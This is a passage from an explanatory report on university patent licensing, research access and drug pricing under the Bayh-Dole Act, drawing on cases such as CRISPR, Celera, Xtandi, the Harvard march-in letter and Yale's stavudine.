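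Academic researchers could use CRISPR freely, but the institutions gave most of the commercial rights to new companies. California licensed its rights to Caribou Biosciences, which Doudna co-founded, and Caribou passed the rights for human medicines to another start-up, Intellia. The Broad Institute gave its rights for human medicines to Editas Medicine, which Zhang co-founded. Charpentier had kept her own rights, and she licensed the ones for human medicines to CRISPR Therapeutics. (OpenAI also licensed a general-purpose technology to one company in 2020, when it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 language model.)

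In a 2017 article in *Science*, the law professors Jorge Contreras and Jacob Sherkow called this "surrogate licensing", because the spin-off takes over the university's job of deciding who else may use the invention. A spin-off has its own investors and products, so it has reasons to refuse a licence to a competitor that a university would accept. It can also hold rights to far more uses than it can develop. A small company can fund perhaps a dozen medicines, but a licence for all human medicines covers about 20,000 genes.

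The economic case for exclusivity applies to a single CRISPR medicine because clinical trials are expensive. But it supports exclusive rights to one gene or disease, not to every medicine that could be made with the method. The Broad Institute partly accepted this. Under its "inclusive innovation" policy, another company can, after an initial period, ask for rights to a gene that Editas is not pursuing.

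Casgevy, a sickle-cell treatment and the first CRISPR medicine to be approved, won US approval in December 2023. Vertex Pharmaceuticals developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics, and exclusive rights probably helped to attract the money for the trials. That month Vertex also agreed to pay Editas, which held exclusive rights to the Broad Institute's patents, $50 million up front for a licence to them. Editas earned this money because another company's medicine succeeded, and a year later it stopped developing its own competing treatment, which had been in trials.

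### Terms that limit exclusivity

A university can write an exclusive licence that gives a company only as much protection as it needs to invest. One way is to limit the field of use. The owner of a new sensor, for example, can license it to one company for medical devices and to another for farm machinery. In Jensen and Thursby's survey, about a third of exclusively licensed inventions had such a limit. The limit achieves less when the field is broad, as the CRISPR licences for "human therapeutics" showed.

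Another danger is shelving, when a company takes exclusive rights to an invention and does nothing with them. An established firm may do this to protect a product it already sells. A start-up usually wants to develop the invention but may run out of money. Goldfarb, Sampson and Ziedonis (2012) noted in *Incentives or Resources* that economists had studied licence terms to prevent shelving, but not the terms universities use to address the particular risks of start-ups.

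Development milestones address both problems by setting dates for steps such as raising money, starting a clinical trial or making the first sale. Many licences only require the company to make a payment when it completes each step, so a company that makes no progress owes no milestone payments. Jensen and Thursby found such payments in 58 percent of licences, although they brought in only 3 percent of licence income. An annual minimum fee, which 78 percent of licences included, at least makes it expensive to hold an idle invention. A missed deadline frees the invention for others only if the university can then end the licence or make it non-exclusive.

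March-in rights offer a remedy for shelving too, but because no agency has ever used them, universities have to rely on their contracts.

Universities can also reserve research rights, which let their own scientists, and often those at other nonprofits, keep using the invention without the company's permission. Economists have tried to measure whether this is enough to protect other researchers.

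The University of Texas combined several of these terms when it licensed a cancer treatment to a company called Gensetix. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary of a related patent case, the university kept the right to use the invention and a limited right to license it for non-commercial purposes. Gensetix could lose its rights if it did not take steps towards commercial use, or start human clinical studies, within a set time. It could also lose them if the companies it sublicensed did not bring the treatment to market.

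Strong termination rights have a drawback for licensees, who have to trust the university not to abuse them. The university's MD Anderson Cancer Center later ended the Gensetix licence, and the company alleged that the centre did so only to sell the patents to a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *MD Anderson Beats Claims Over Wrongful Cancer Patent Termination* (2026) reports that a Texas appeals court ruled in June 2026 that the centre, as a government body, was immune from the claims, so the court did not have to decide whether the allegation was true.

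A company will allow for this risk before it signs. In the $50 million example, suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that the university will cancel its exclusivity after the medicine succeeds, cutting its earnings from $800 million to $200 million. Its average earnings from a success are then $500 million, just enough to break even, so it will refuse the licence if the risk is any higher. A university can keep this risk low by tying termination to events that the company controls and a court can check, such as failing to start a trial by a certain date.

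### The gap in a Texas A&M licence

In September 2026 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, decided a dispute about an exclusive licence that did not cover one important possibility. Kiran Gunnam invented ways to send data reliably over noisy channels while he was a doctoral student at Texas A&M University, and the university patented them. In 2014 his wife, Annapurna Yarlagadda, co-founded TexasLDPC to develop and sublicense the technology.

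According to the trial judge (Bibas 2023, *TexasLDPC Inc. v. Broadcom Inc*), TexasLDPC sued the chipmaker Broadcom in December 2018 for infringing the patents and copyrights. By the summer of 2019 it had no money left to develop or license the technology. After that its only activity was the lawsuit, which its lawyers had agreed to work on for a share of any winnings.

Under the contract, the licence did end automatically if the company went bankrupt, for example, or if it "ceases its business operations". But the contract did not define those operations, and it had no rule for a company that stopped developing the technology but kept suing. Bibas concluded that the operations were development and licensing. The contract's opening clauses mentioned the university's wish to commercialise the technology for the public benefit and never mentioned enforcement. He ruled that the licence had therefore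 ended in 2019, and that the case could not continue unless Texas A&M, which owned the patents, was a party.

On 14 September 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal of TexasLDPC's infringement suit against Broadcom. Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Reverses Dismissal of TexasLDPC's Infringement Suit Against Broadcom*, reports that TexasLDPC had sued without Texas A&M as a co-plaintiff. The decision is precedential, so it will guide later cases (Esfandiari, 2026). The court held that TexasLDPC had not lost its right to sue by switching its business to enforcement, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Saves Broadcom IP Suit, Says License Was Intact*. The court did not decide whether Broadcom had infringed.

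Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses* reports lawyers' advice that universities now need to decide early how they want companies to use their patents. A non-practising entity (NPE) is a company that owns or controls patents but makes no products. An NPE clause could make a licence non-exclusive if the licensee has not spent a stated amount on development in the past year, regardless of any lawsuits it has under way. Several leading universities had already warned in shared licensing guidelines in 2007 about dealing with companies that mainly collect patents and sue.

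But Texas A&M may not have wanted such a clause. The licence gave the university a share of any money from lawsuits, and another provision barred it from ending an unprofitable licence while a lawsuit was under way. When Broadcom argued that the licence had lapsed, the university signed a new agreement with TexasLDPC stating that "business operations" had always included enforcement. If TexasLDPC wins, the university will receive part of the award, even though the company stopped developing the technology in 2019.

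## Does private control of research results slow other researchers?

The research rights that universities reserve in their licences do not cover everyone. A company developing a diagnostic test, or an academic whose work might turn into a product, may still need the owner's permission to build on a result. In 1998 Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* that useful biomedical research might not happen if too many owners could refuse permission, a situation they called an "anticommons".

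### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the amount of later work on owned and unowned research can't by itself show whether ownership slows other researchers. People tend to claim ownership of results that look valuable, and other researchers are also keener to build on those results.

Comparing patented genes with unpatented ones can make patents seem to help research even when they harm it, because inventors may patent the more promising genes. Suppose that, without patents, 100 promising genes would each attract 10 later papers and 100 others would attract 2 each. If inventors patent 80 of the promising genes and 20 of the others, and a patent cuts later papers by a quarter, the patented genes average 6.3 papers and the unpatented ones 3.6.

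Real gene patents show the same pattern. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patented genes looked more valuable than other genes before anyone patented them. The American Economic Association's summary of their work describes this as selection bias. To avoid this bias, economists look for results whose legal status changed or differed for reasons largely unrelated to how promising they were.

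### Celera's genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post their data online within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to do the same in three years. Both published incomplete drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft. For up to two years, the sequences of 1,682 genes (about 6 percent of those now known) were available only from Celera.

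Celera controlled these genes mainly by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew the data would soon be free, but Celera's head, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it".

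Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with those that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009 Celera's genes had drawn an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and laboratories used 3 percent of Celera's genes in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. These gaps exaggerate the harm, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. After Williams adjusted for how many papers each gene had attracted before 2001, the gap in papers shrank by more than half and the gap in tests by about 40 percent.

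She then followed individual genes over time. The number of papers about a Celera gene rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had simply saved up their results until the restrictions ended, the rise would have been a short burst.

The cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year. The two groups were soon the subject of similar numbers of papers each year. But scientists had identified fewer links to traits (such as diseases) for the genes released in 2003, and that group was still behind at the end of the decade. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of private control had permanently set research back by a full year.

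Across these tests, she estimated the loss at roughly 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development. The estimates for papers alone range from 12 to 45 percent depending on the method, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on other genes instead, which would make the loss to science as a whole smaller.

The study also does not show that the public would have been better off without Celera. After the company appeared, the public project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If they were right, all the research that used the genome started sooner because of Celera. Williams suggested that a public body could have kept this benefit by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

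### Patents on genes

A gene patent might seem more restrictive than a contract that lapses within two years. Economists had reason to expect a large effect when Sampat and Williams presented their work on gene patents in 2014. Digitopoly's blog post on the new paper, *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), said earlier work suggested that patents and similar rights might deter more than 30 percent of follow-on innovation.

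Sampat and Williams compared genes in patent applications that the US patent office granted with genes in applications that it refused. Somebody had thought each of these genes worth patenting, which removes much of the selection problem. Since the office might still have refused the weaker applications, they also used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and which one handles an application is largely a matter of luck. If patents deterred research, there should have been less research on genes whose applications went to lenient examiners.

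Neither approach showed an important average effect on later scientific research or commercial investment. Individual cases can still differ from the average, and Myriad did stop other laboratories from offering breast cancer tests. Comparing granted and refused applications would also miss any harm done while an application is pending, because that harm would affect both groups.

### DuPont's engineered mice

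In the 1980s scientists learned to alter the genes of mice to study human diseases. Three patented methods became standard tools. The University of Utah held the patent on "knock-out" mice, which lack a chosen gene, but never enforced it against other researchers. The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two methods. One produced the Oncomouse, a cancer-prone mouse that a Harvard laboratory had developed partly with DuPont's money. The other, Cre-lox, can switch off a gene in a single tissue.

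DuPont's licence required scientists to report their progress every year and limited how they could share mice with colleagues. It also gave the company "reach-through" rights, meaning a share of the income from any commercial product that the research led to. Few universities signed. A laboratory that could not get a suitable mouse could make its own, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

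The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most academic medical research, negotiated new terms with DuPont in 1998 and 1999. Academics got a free licence without reach-through rights, and the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, could supply the animals under a one-page agreement.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements as a natural experiment. Each new type of mouse has a paper that describes it, and scientists who use the mouse normally cite that paper. An earlier draft (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) covers 2,171 such papers and their citations up to 2006. Before the agreements, citations to papers on DuPont-controlled mice and on knock-out mice had followed similar trends.

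Afterwards, annual citations to the papers on DuPont-controlled mice rose by about 30 percent relative to the others. The gain grew from 22 percent in the first three years to 43 percent later. It was larger for Cre-lox (47 percent) than for the Oncomouse (27 percent), probably because the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying Oncomice in defiance of DuPont. Most of the increase came from senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 13 percent for previous users. The new papers also covered subjects that earlier work on the same mice had not.

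In the published version of their study, Murray and colleagues found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the usual worry that people will stop making new tools if they cannot control them.

DuPont kept its patents throughout. Researchers benefited from both better licence terms and an easier supply of animals, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. It covered academics, so it provides little evidence about companies, and only 28 of the papers described Cre-lox mice.

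### What happens when the patent arrives after the paper

University scientists often publish a discovery and apply for a patent on it at about the same time. The paper appears within months, but the patent may take years. Other researchers therefore use the discovery both before and after the patent is granted.

*Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) studied 340 articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published between 1997 and 1999. The US patent office later granted matching patents for 169 of them, on average about three years after publication. The study compared citations to each patented article before and after the grant, and used the unpatented articles to account for how citations normally rise and fall with age.

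Citations to the articles fell by 9 to 17 percent after the patents were granted. The decline grew over the following years and was especially clear for articles by public-sector scientists. Noonan (2009), on a patent law blog, objected that the sample was small and came from a single journal, where any effect was most likely to appear. He argued that such a weak result there counts against the anticommons theory. He is right that the number may not hold for other kinds of research. But the decline is statistically reliable within the sample, and biotechnology, the field it covers, matters a great deal to university patenting.

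A patent may also affect science indirectly. In an overview of their work, Murray and Stern pointed to material transfer agreements, the contracts a laboratory signs before another laboratory sends it cells, animals or chemicals. The terms of these contracts may matter more to a scientist than the patent itself.

### Patents that a court cancels

These studies all concern the life sciences. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) covers a range of industries, using decisions of the Federal Circuit. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each of the court's cases, and some judges are more inclined than others to rule a patent invalid, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance. Later applicants must still cite a relevant patent after a court has invalidated it, so citations remain a usable measure of later innovation that builds on it.

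When a court cancelled a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50 percent on average. The increase began only after two years, which fits new development work better than publicity from the court case. But for most patents the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a category that included biotechnology), but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The increase came entirely from patents owned by large firms, and the additional citations came from small firms.

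Patents that reach an appeal court are unusually valuable, and their owners are willing to fight for them, so the 50 percent figure does not describe ordinary patents. Galasso and Schankerman also warned that taking away an existing patent is different from never granting one. By the time a patent is taken away, the inventor has done the work, and a small company may have used the patent to attract investors.

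### Why the results differ

The studies report their effects in different ways, so the table converts all five to the percentage reduction caused by the restriction. For example, if removing a restriction raises citations by 30 percent, the restriction had been cutting them by about 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3). The percentages are still not strictly comparable because they cover different outcomes (papers, citations and tests).

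| Study | What limited use | Estimated cut in later work |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Celera's contracts | 20–30% |
| Murray and colleagues | DuPont's licence terms on patented mice | about 23% |
| Murray and Stern | A patent on a published discovery | 9–17% |
| Sampat and Williams | Gene patents | no important effect on average |
| Galasso and Schankerman | Patents that owners defended on appeal | about 33% |

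In biomedical research, secrecy and restrictive contracts have done more measured harm than patents themselves. The largest figure in the table comes from patents, but from a small and heavily contested group. In computing and electronics, patents that large companies defend in court can also be a serious obstacle.

One reason for the difference is that a patent makes the result public. An applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office usually publishes the application 18 months after filing. Anyone can then read the description, check it and look for another way to reach the same goal. The owner of a secret doesn't have to disclose it, and a secret has no expiry date. Celera's database fell in between, because people could view the sequences but not copy them into public databases.

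Patent owners also tend to tolerate academic research. In surveys by John Walsh, Wesley Cohen and Charlene Cho, biomedical academics seldom dropped a project because of a patent, and many gave patents little attention. They had more trouble getting materials and data from other laboratories. The law does not require patent owners to be this tolerant, since the Federal Circuit ruled in 2002, in a case against Duke University, that academic research has almost no general exemption from patent claims. But to stop the research, a patent owner has to notice the infringement and decide that suing is worthwhile, while someone who controls a database or a colony of mice can refuse to share it.

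Vague contract terms can deter researchers even when the owner means to allow their work. Celera formally permitted academic research, but one scientist told Williams she was not sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

### Why owners and followers fail to agree

In principle, private control need not block follow-on products, because the owner and the developer can split the gain from any product worth more than it costs. This works best if they agree on a licence before the developer spends money, since afterwards the owner can demand most of the profit. But according to figures that Williams cites, only 23 percent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed that early. A company that approached Celera in advance also had to reveal its idea to a firm that developed genetic products itself.

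In Galasso and Schankerman's model, a licensing deal can fail when a patent owner doesn't know what a product that builds on the patent is worth. Suppose the product costs $60 million to develop and will be worth either $70 million or $110 million. The developer knows which, but the owner doesn't and makes a single offer. The developer would accept a fee of $10 million in either case, but would pay $50 million only for the more valuable product. If the two values are equally likely, the higher fee earns the owner $25 million on average, so the owner asks for it, and half the time nobody develops the product.

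Without the earlier patent, two rival developers could each pursue the new product without permission. Only one of them can win the patent on it, so if both invest, each expects to lose money. As a result, neither is certain to invest, and in the model there is a 74 percent chance that at least one does. In this case the earlier patent reduces the chance of a product to 50 percent.

A patent can also make follow-on research more likely. If there is only a one in ten chance that the product is worth $110 million, the owner does better with the $10 million fee, and the single licensee always goes ahead. Without the patent, the chance that the work goes ahead is only 54 percent. The patent helps by settling who will do the research, which may be why the average effect of patents is so small in some fields.

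Negotiation is probably hardest when many small users face one large owner. Two large companies can often trade permissions because each holds patents the other needs, but a start-up has little to offer. The owner also has to spend time on each small licence for a modest return. DuPont's dealings with universities were similar in some ways until the NIH negotiated one set of terms for all of them.

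Weaker patents might not always lead to more open research, because an owner who cannot get a patent may choose secrecy instead. After Myriad lost its gene patents in 2013, it still kept its records of what individual mutations mean private. AI companies can keep other researchers out without a patent by not releasing their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

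## Have the public's safeguards on price and access worked?

The licence terms that discourage shelving and protect research rarely affect what patients pay. The public has other safeguards on price. Federal agencies can use march-in rights once a product is on sale, and funders and universities can bargain over price and supply before they sign a licence.

### A dozen petitions and no orders

Anyone can ask an agency to march in. According to GAO, agencies have received about a dozen petitions since 1980, most of them about the price of a drug or other medical product, and have refused them all. The government keeps no official public list of petitions, so GAO used a timeline compiled by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines.

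The earliest petition, in 1997, was about access. CellPro, a small company in Washington state, made a device that separated stem cells from bone marrow for cancer patients. A court had found that CellPro infringed patents held by Johns Hopkins University, whose licensee, Baxter, was still seeking approval for a rival device. CellPro asked the health department to order a licence. The NIH refused, noting that Hopkins and Baxter would let CellPro's device stay on the market until regulators approved an alternative.

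Price came up in 2004, after Abbott raised the US price of its HIV drug Norvir by about 400 percent. Abbott had developed the drug with help from a federal grant. After a public hearing, the NIH declined to act. It said that patients could still get the drug and that Congress should deal with drug prices.

In 2010 patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, petitioned the NIH because contamination at a factory had reduced their doses of Genzyme's drug Fabrazyme. The statute explicitly mentions unmet health needs, so this was probably a stronger case than Norvir. The agency still refused, mainly because a new manufacturer would have needed years of testing before it could sell a substitute, and Genzyme expected to restore supply sooner. A compulsory licence removes the patent obstacle, but a competitor still needs a factory and regulatory approval.

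Both sides of the dispute over price appeal to what Congress meant by "reasonable terms". In 2001 Peter Arno and Michael Davis argued in a law review article that the phrase naturally includes price. Senators Bayh and Dole replied in the *Washington Post* in 2002 that their law "did not intend that government set prices on resulting products". Their letter is some evidence of what Congress meant, but they wrote it more than two decades after the vote, and courts give more weight to a law's text than to its sponsors' later recollections.

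### Xtandi

The petition over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi had better prospects than most, because the drug's public funding was clear and its price was much higher in the United States than elsewhere. One person GAO interviewed put the price for some US patients at about $190,000 a year in 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other high-income countries.

The health department cited wide availability when it refused the last petition in March 2023. It also argued that marching in would not be an effective way to lower the price, because the procedure was long and the patents had limited time left. The three patents in the petitions expire between May 2026 and August 2027, so they had between three and four and a half years to run at the time.

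The argument about time was reasonable in 2023 but much weaker in 2016, when patients and campaigners first petitioned and the patents had more than ten years left. When an agency takes years to consider a petition, it uses up the time in which a licence would help.

The legal ground an agency chooses also affects how soon its order takes effect. Appeals automatically pause an order based on "practical application", the usual ground for complaints about price, but not one based on health needs. KEI (2026) lists this pause among the parts of the Act that need reform. It also proposes that agencies report on the consequences of refusing a petition, which would at least make delay visible.

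In 2022 Congress gave the government a more direct power by letting Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs. Medicare chose Xtandi for its second round of negotiations, and in November 2025 it announced a price of $7,004 for a 30-day supply, down from a list price of $13,480. The new price starts in January 2027, about eleven years after the first petition and only months before the last of the three patents expires, and it applies only to Medicare patients. But to negotiate it, officials did not have to prove who had paid for the research or what Congress meant in the 1980 Bayh-Dole Act.

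### The draft guidance on price

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Act's regulations. In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, it proposed a rule that would have barred agencies from marching in on the basis of price alone. President Biden's administration dropped that provision, and in December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price as one factor.

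Under the draft, an agency could ask whether a product's price kept its benefits from being available on reasonable terms, or whether a company was exploiting a health or safety need with an "extreme and unjustified" price. The guidance would not have bound any agency, and it did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight hypothetical scenarios discussed price, and they were about water purification and respiratory masks in an emergency. Three scenarios dealt with drug development, but none of them considered price as a reason to march in.

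GAO counted 51,762 comments for or against the march-in guidance, from 29,202 commenters, and about 91 percent were in favor. IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO* (2026) complains that the auditors buried the fact that 46,681 of the 47,337 supportive comments followed templates. That is a good reason not to read the total as a poll, but about 92 percent of the opposing comments also followed templates. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 were in favor and 366 against. All 52 universities that commented were opposed.

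As of December 2025, NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance. Officials told GAO that agencies and other interested groups disagreed about it and that priorities had changed under the new administration. Zhang (2025) reported in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that the administration had not withdrawn the guidance. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a student-founded group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues that the delay leaves patients exposed to high prices for drugs they helped to fund.

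Finished guidance would probably have affected few drugs. March-in rights cover only subject inventions, so they are of little use when other patents also protect a product. GAO cites work by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat, who studied the 883 new drugs approved in the US from 1985 to 2022. Of these, 68 (8 percent) had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18 (2 percent) had patents that all disclosed it. For the other 50, patent holders could still sue a rival with a compulsory licence over the remaining patents.

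The count may be low, because some patent owners fail to disclose federal support and the study left out biological drugs such as antibodies. GAO separately identified 34 drugs that companies had developed using NIH research, and reported that a lack of public information made them difficult to identify. The safeguards could still make a large difference to patients who take the few drugs they cover. A policy for drug prices in general would need a power that applies regardless of who funded the original discovery.

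### Would price review scare off investors?

Opponents of the guidance worry more about the inventions that companies would decline to license than about those 18 drugs. Of the 52 university comments, 29 predicted that price-based march-in would make licensing harder, and 32 expressed particular concern about start-ups and small businesses. The universities also had their own income at stake, and 32 comments mentioned the effect on their technology transfer offices. Manchester (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that the Act provides no basis for regulating prices.

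The size of the deterrent depends on how likely investors think intervention is. If investors in the hypothetical $50 million medicine see a 5 percent chance that an agency will march in after a success, cutting earnings from $800 million to $200 million, the company's expected profit falls from $30 million to $27 million and it still goes ahead. The same risk would stop a project that was already close to breaking even.

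If investors can choose between two similar medicines and only one relies on federally funded patents, even a small risk of price review is a reason to choose the other. Price review could therefore reduce university licensing by more than it reduced the number of new medicines. Nobody has been able to measure either effect, because no agency has ever marched in.

Defenders of the present system also argue that march-in rights do some good even when agencies don't use them. Several people told GAO that the power is valuable because it gives agencies leverage to get inventions developed, and officials at the NIH, the Defense Department and NASA had expressed similar views in 2009. This is plausible when a company has left an invention idle, since it may start work or give up its rights to avoid a dispute. But the evidence is mostly testimony. University officials told GAO that their licences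 already set deadlines and that they rarely have to remind licensees of them, so march-in rights may add little.

The leverage argument is much weaker for price. In the same example, a company that sees a 5 percent chance of losing $600 million would give up at most $30 million to avoid it, or less than 4 percent of its earnings. After 45 years of refusals, companies probably think the chance is even lower. A threat credible enough to lower prices substantially would also start to worry investors. Agencies can't easily gain this leverage without deterring some investment, unless they state in advance which prices they would accept.

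During the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said publicly that he might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. The government had a different power in that case, under a law that lets it use any patent for its own purposes and pay compensation afterwards. Bayer had good reason to take the threat seriously, because the government needed no lengthy procedure, was buying 100 million pills itself, and had generic makers ready to supply them.

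### The threat against Harvard

On 8 August 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Harvard University that his department was reviewing all the university's federally funded patents and starting march-in proceedings. In a two-page letter, which he posted on X, he accused Harvard of reporting inventions late, neglecting American manufacturing and failing to put inventions to use. Patel and Yoon report in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents* that the letter did not identify any patent that broke the rules.

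Harvard was already in a wider conflict with the administration. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) reports that in April 2025 officials demanded federal oversight of the university's hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2 billion of its research funding. The two sides were discussing a settlement when the patent letter arrived.

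Lutnick gave Harvard four weeks, until 5 September, to list every patent that came from federal grants, how each was being used and who held licences, CBS News reported. A Harvard spokesperson called the demand "retaliatory". *March-In Rights Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, points out that universities already send much of this information to the government through its invention reporting system.

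The letter also did not follow the march-in procedure. An agency must first write to the owner about a specific concern and try to settle it informally. If that fails, its formal notice must state the facts and the field of use in which it wants a licence. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* notes that Lutnick skipped these steps and asked Harvard for proof of compliance after declaring that it had not complied. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and much of Harvard's patented work comes from medical research, which the health department mostly funds.

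Harvard may have had more to fear from the agencies' power to take ownership of an invention when a university misses a reporting deadline, because regulators removed the time limit on that power during Trump's first term. A search of a large enough patent portfolio will probably turn up a late form. Losing ownership would also hurt the companies that hold Harvard's more than 900 active licences, even though they had done nothing wrong.

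People on both sides of the drug-pricing debate objected to the Harvard letter. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) responded that the Act had succeeded because the government applied it "consistently and faithfully". Justin Mendoza of UAEM, who supports using march-in to lower drug prices, told Higher Ed Dive that the move looked like an abuse because it did not identify any overpriced or scarce product. Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, said there was no stated legal theory and "a political motivation" seemed clear.

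The government has not announced any march-in order or seizure of a Harvard patent. GAO reported in February 2026, six months after the letter, that no agency had ever used the march-in power. But the administration gave up very little by making the threat. The discretion that let one administration after another refuse to act on prices also let a cabinet secretary use the law to apply pressure in an unrelated dispute.

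### The "reasonable pricing" clause

A funder has more bargaining power before it signs an agreement, while the company still needs something from it. (The attorneys general of California and Delaware had this kind of power in 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent to restructure.) The NIH tried to use its bargaining power in 1989, after a public outcry over the price of AZT, the first HIV drug. Government scientists had helped show that AZT worked, and its manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, launched it at as much as $10,000 a year.

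The NIH's new clause called for "a reasonable relationship between the pricing of a licensed product", the public money invested in it and the public's health needs. It applied to exclusive licences for inventions from the NIH's own laboratories and to cooperative research and development agreements, in which a company works with a federal laboratory and gets the first chance to license the resulting inventions. It did not cover university inventions.

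Companies complained that they could not tell which prices the NIH would accept, and the agency had no settled method for judging them. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, held two public forums in 1994 and dropped the reasonable pricing clause in April 1995. He concluded that it had driven companies away from useful research without any offsetting benefit to the public.

The number of new cooperative agreements then rose from about 30 in 1995 to more than 80 in 1996 and about 150 in 1997. Defenders of the Bayh-Dole Act cite this rise more than any other evidence that conditions on price deter companies, and it is the closest thing to a test of whether they do.

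Critics reply that many of the additional agreements were of a new type. In 1996 the NIH introduced a simpler "materials" agreement, under which a company mainly supplies a compound or other research material, which is a smaller commitment than developing a drug. KEI therefore charts standard and materials agreements separately. Research on biotechnology was also growing quickly in those years, and the law that created the agreements dated only from 1986, so there are too few years before the clause to show the normal trend.

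The clause probably did put off some companies, since several had objected to it openly, but the jump in the total exaggerates the effect. The clause was also unusually vague. Companies could not forecast what a "reasonable" price would be, whereas they can calculate how much a specific price limit will cost them. In 2023 the drug company Regeneron accepted a specific limit in a $326 million contract with the health department to develop a COVID-19 antibody treatment. The contract required that the treatment's US list price not exceed the price in comparable countries. This is only one contract, and it came with a large payment.

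### Yale and stavudine

In the 1980s the Yale pharmacologists William Prusoff and Tai-Shun Lin found that a compound called stavudine blocked HIV. Yale patented this use and gave an exclusive licence to Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the drug as Zerit. By 2001 it was a standard part of treatment in rich countries, but few patients could afford it in South Africa, which had more people with HIV than almost any other country.

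In February 2001 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked Yale to let it import generic copies of the drug into South Africa, where they would cost roughly a thirtieth of Bristol-Myers Squibb's price. Yale replied that it had given the company exclusive rights and only the company could agree. Law students organised a campaign, which Prusoff publicly supported. On 14 March Bristol-Myers Squibb announced that it would not enforce the patent in South Africa and would sell its own version there for 15 cents a day. A South African manufacturer, Aspen Pharmacare, later received formal permission to make the drug.

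The campaign took about a month, far less than any march-in petition, but it had unusual advantages. The inventor was alive and sympathetic, Indian companies already made the drug, and South Africa brought in so little of Zerit's revenue that neither Yale nor the company lost much. Drug companies were also under heavy criticism that spring for suing the South African government over a law on cheaper medicines. Yale's licence had not reserved the right to supply poor countries, so patients depended on publicity and the company's consent.

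### What universities promised afterwards

The students' campaign grew into UAEM, which pressed universities to write access into their licences from the start. In 2007 leading universities published shared licensing guidelines that encouraged them to consider patients in developing countries. In 2009 Harvard, Yale and several other universities adopted a joint statement with more specific methods, such as not seeking patents in poor countries or requiring licensees to sell there at reduced prices.

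Some universities have acted on these ideas. In 2017 Johns Hopkins licensed its rights in sutezolid, a possible tuberculosis drug, to the Medicines Patent Pool, a United Nations-backed body that passes licences on to other manufacturers. But the pledges recommend methods without committing universities to use them in any given licence, and outsiders can't count how often access terms appear because most licences are confidential. The pledges also focus on poor countries and would not have lowered Xtandi's price for American patients.

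Practice can vary widely within one university. The University of California's Berkeley campus was an early promoter of what it called socially responsible licensing, which included royalty-free terms for poor countries. Yet when the Indian patent office refused a patent on Xtandi in 2016, the university challenged the decision in court, although India's generic companies could have supplied the drug much more cheaply.

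### Oxford and AstraZeneca

Oxford University made a stronger promise in April 2020, while developing a COVID-19 vaccine. By default, it offered companies non-exclusive, royalty-free licences to its pandemic inventions, for products they would supply free, at cost or at a small margin during the pandemic, as determined by the World Health Organization (WHO). Before the end of the month, Oxford had instead agreed to give AstraZeneca an exclusive licence for the vaccine.

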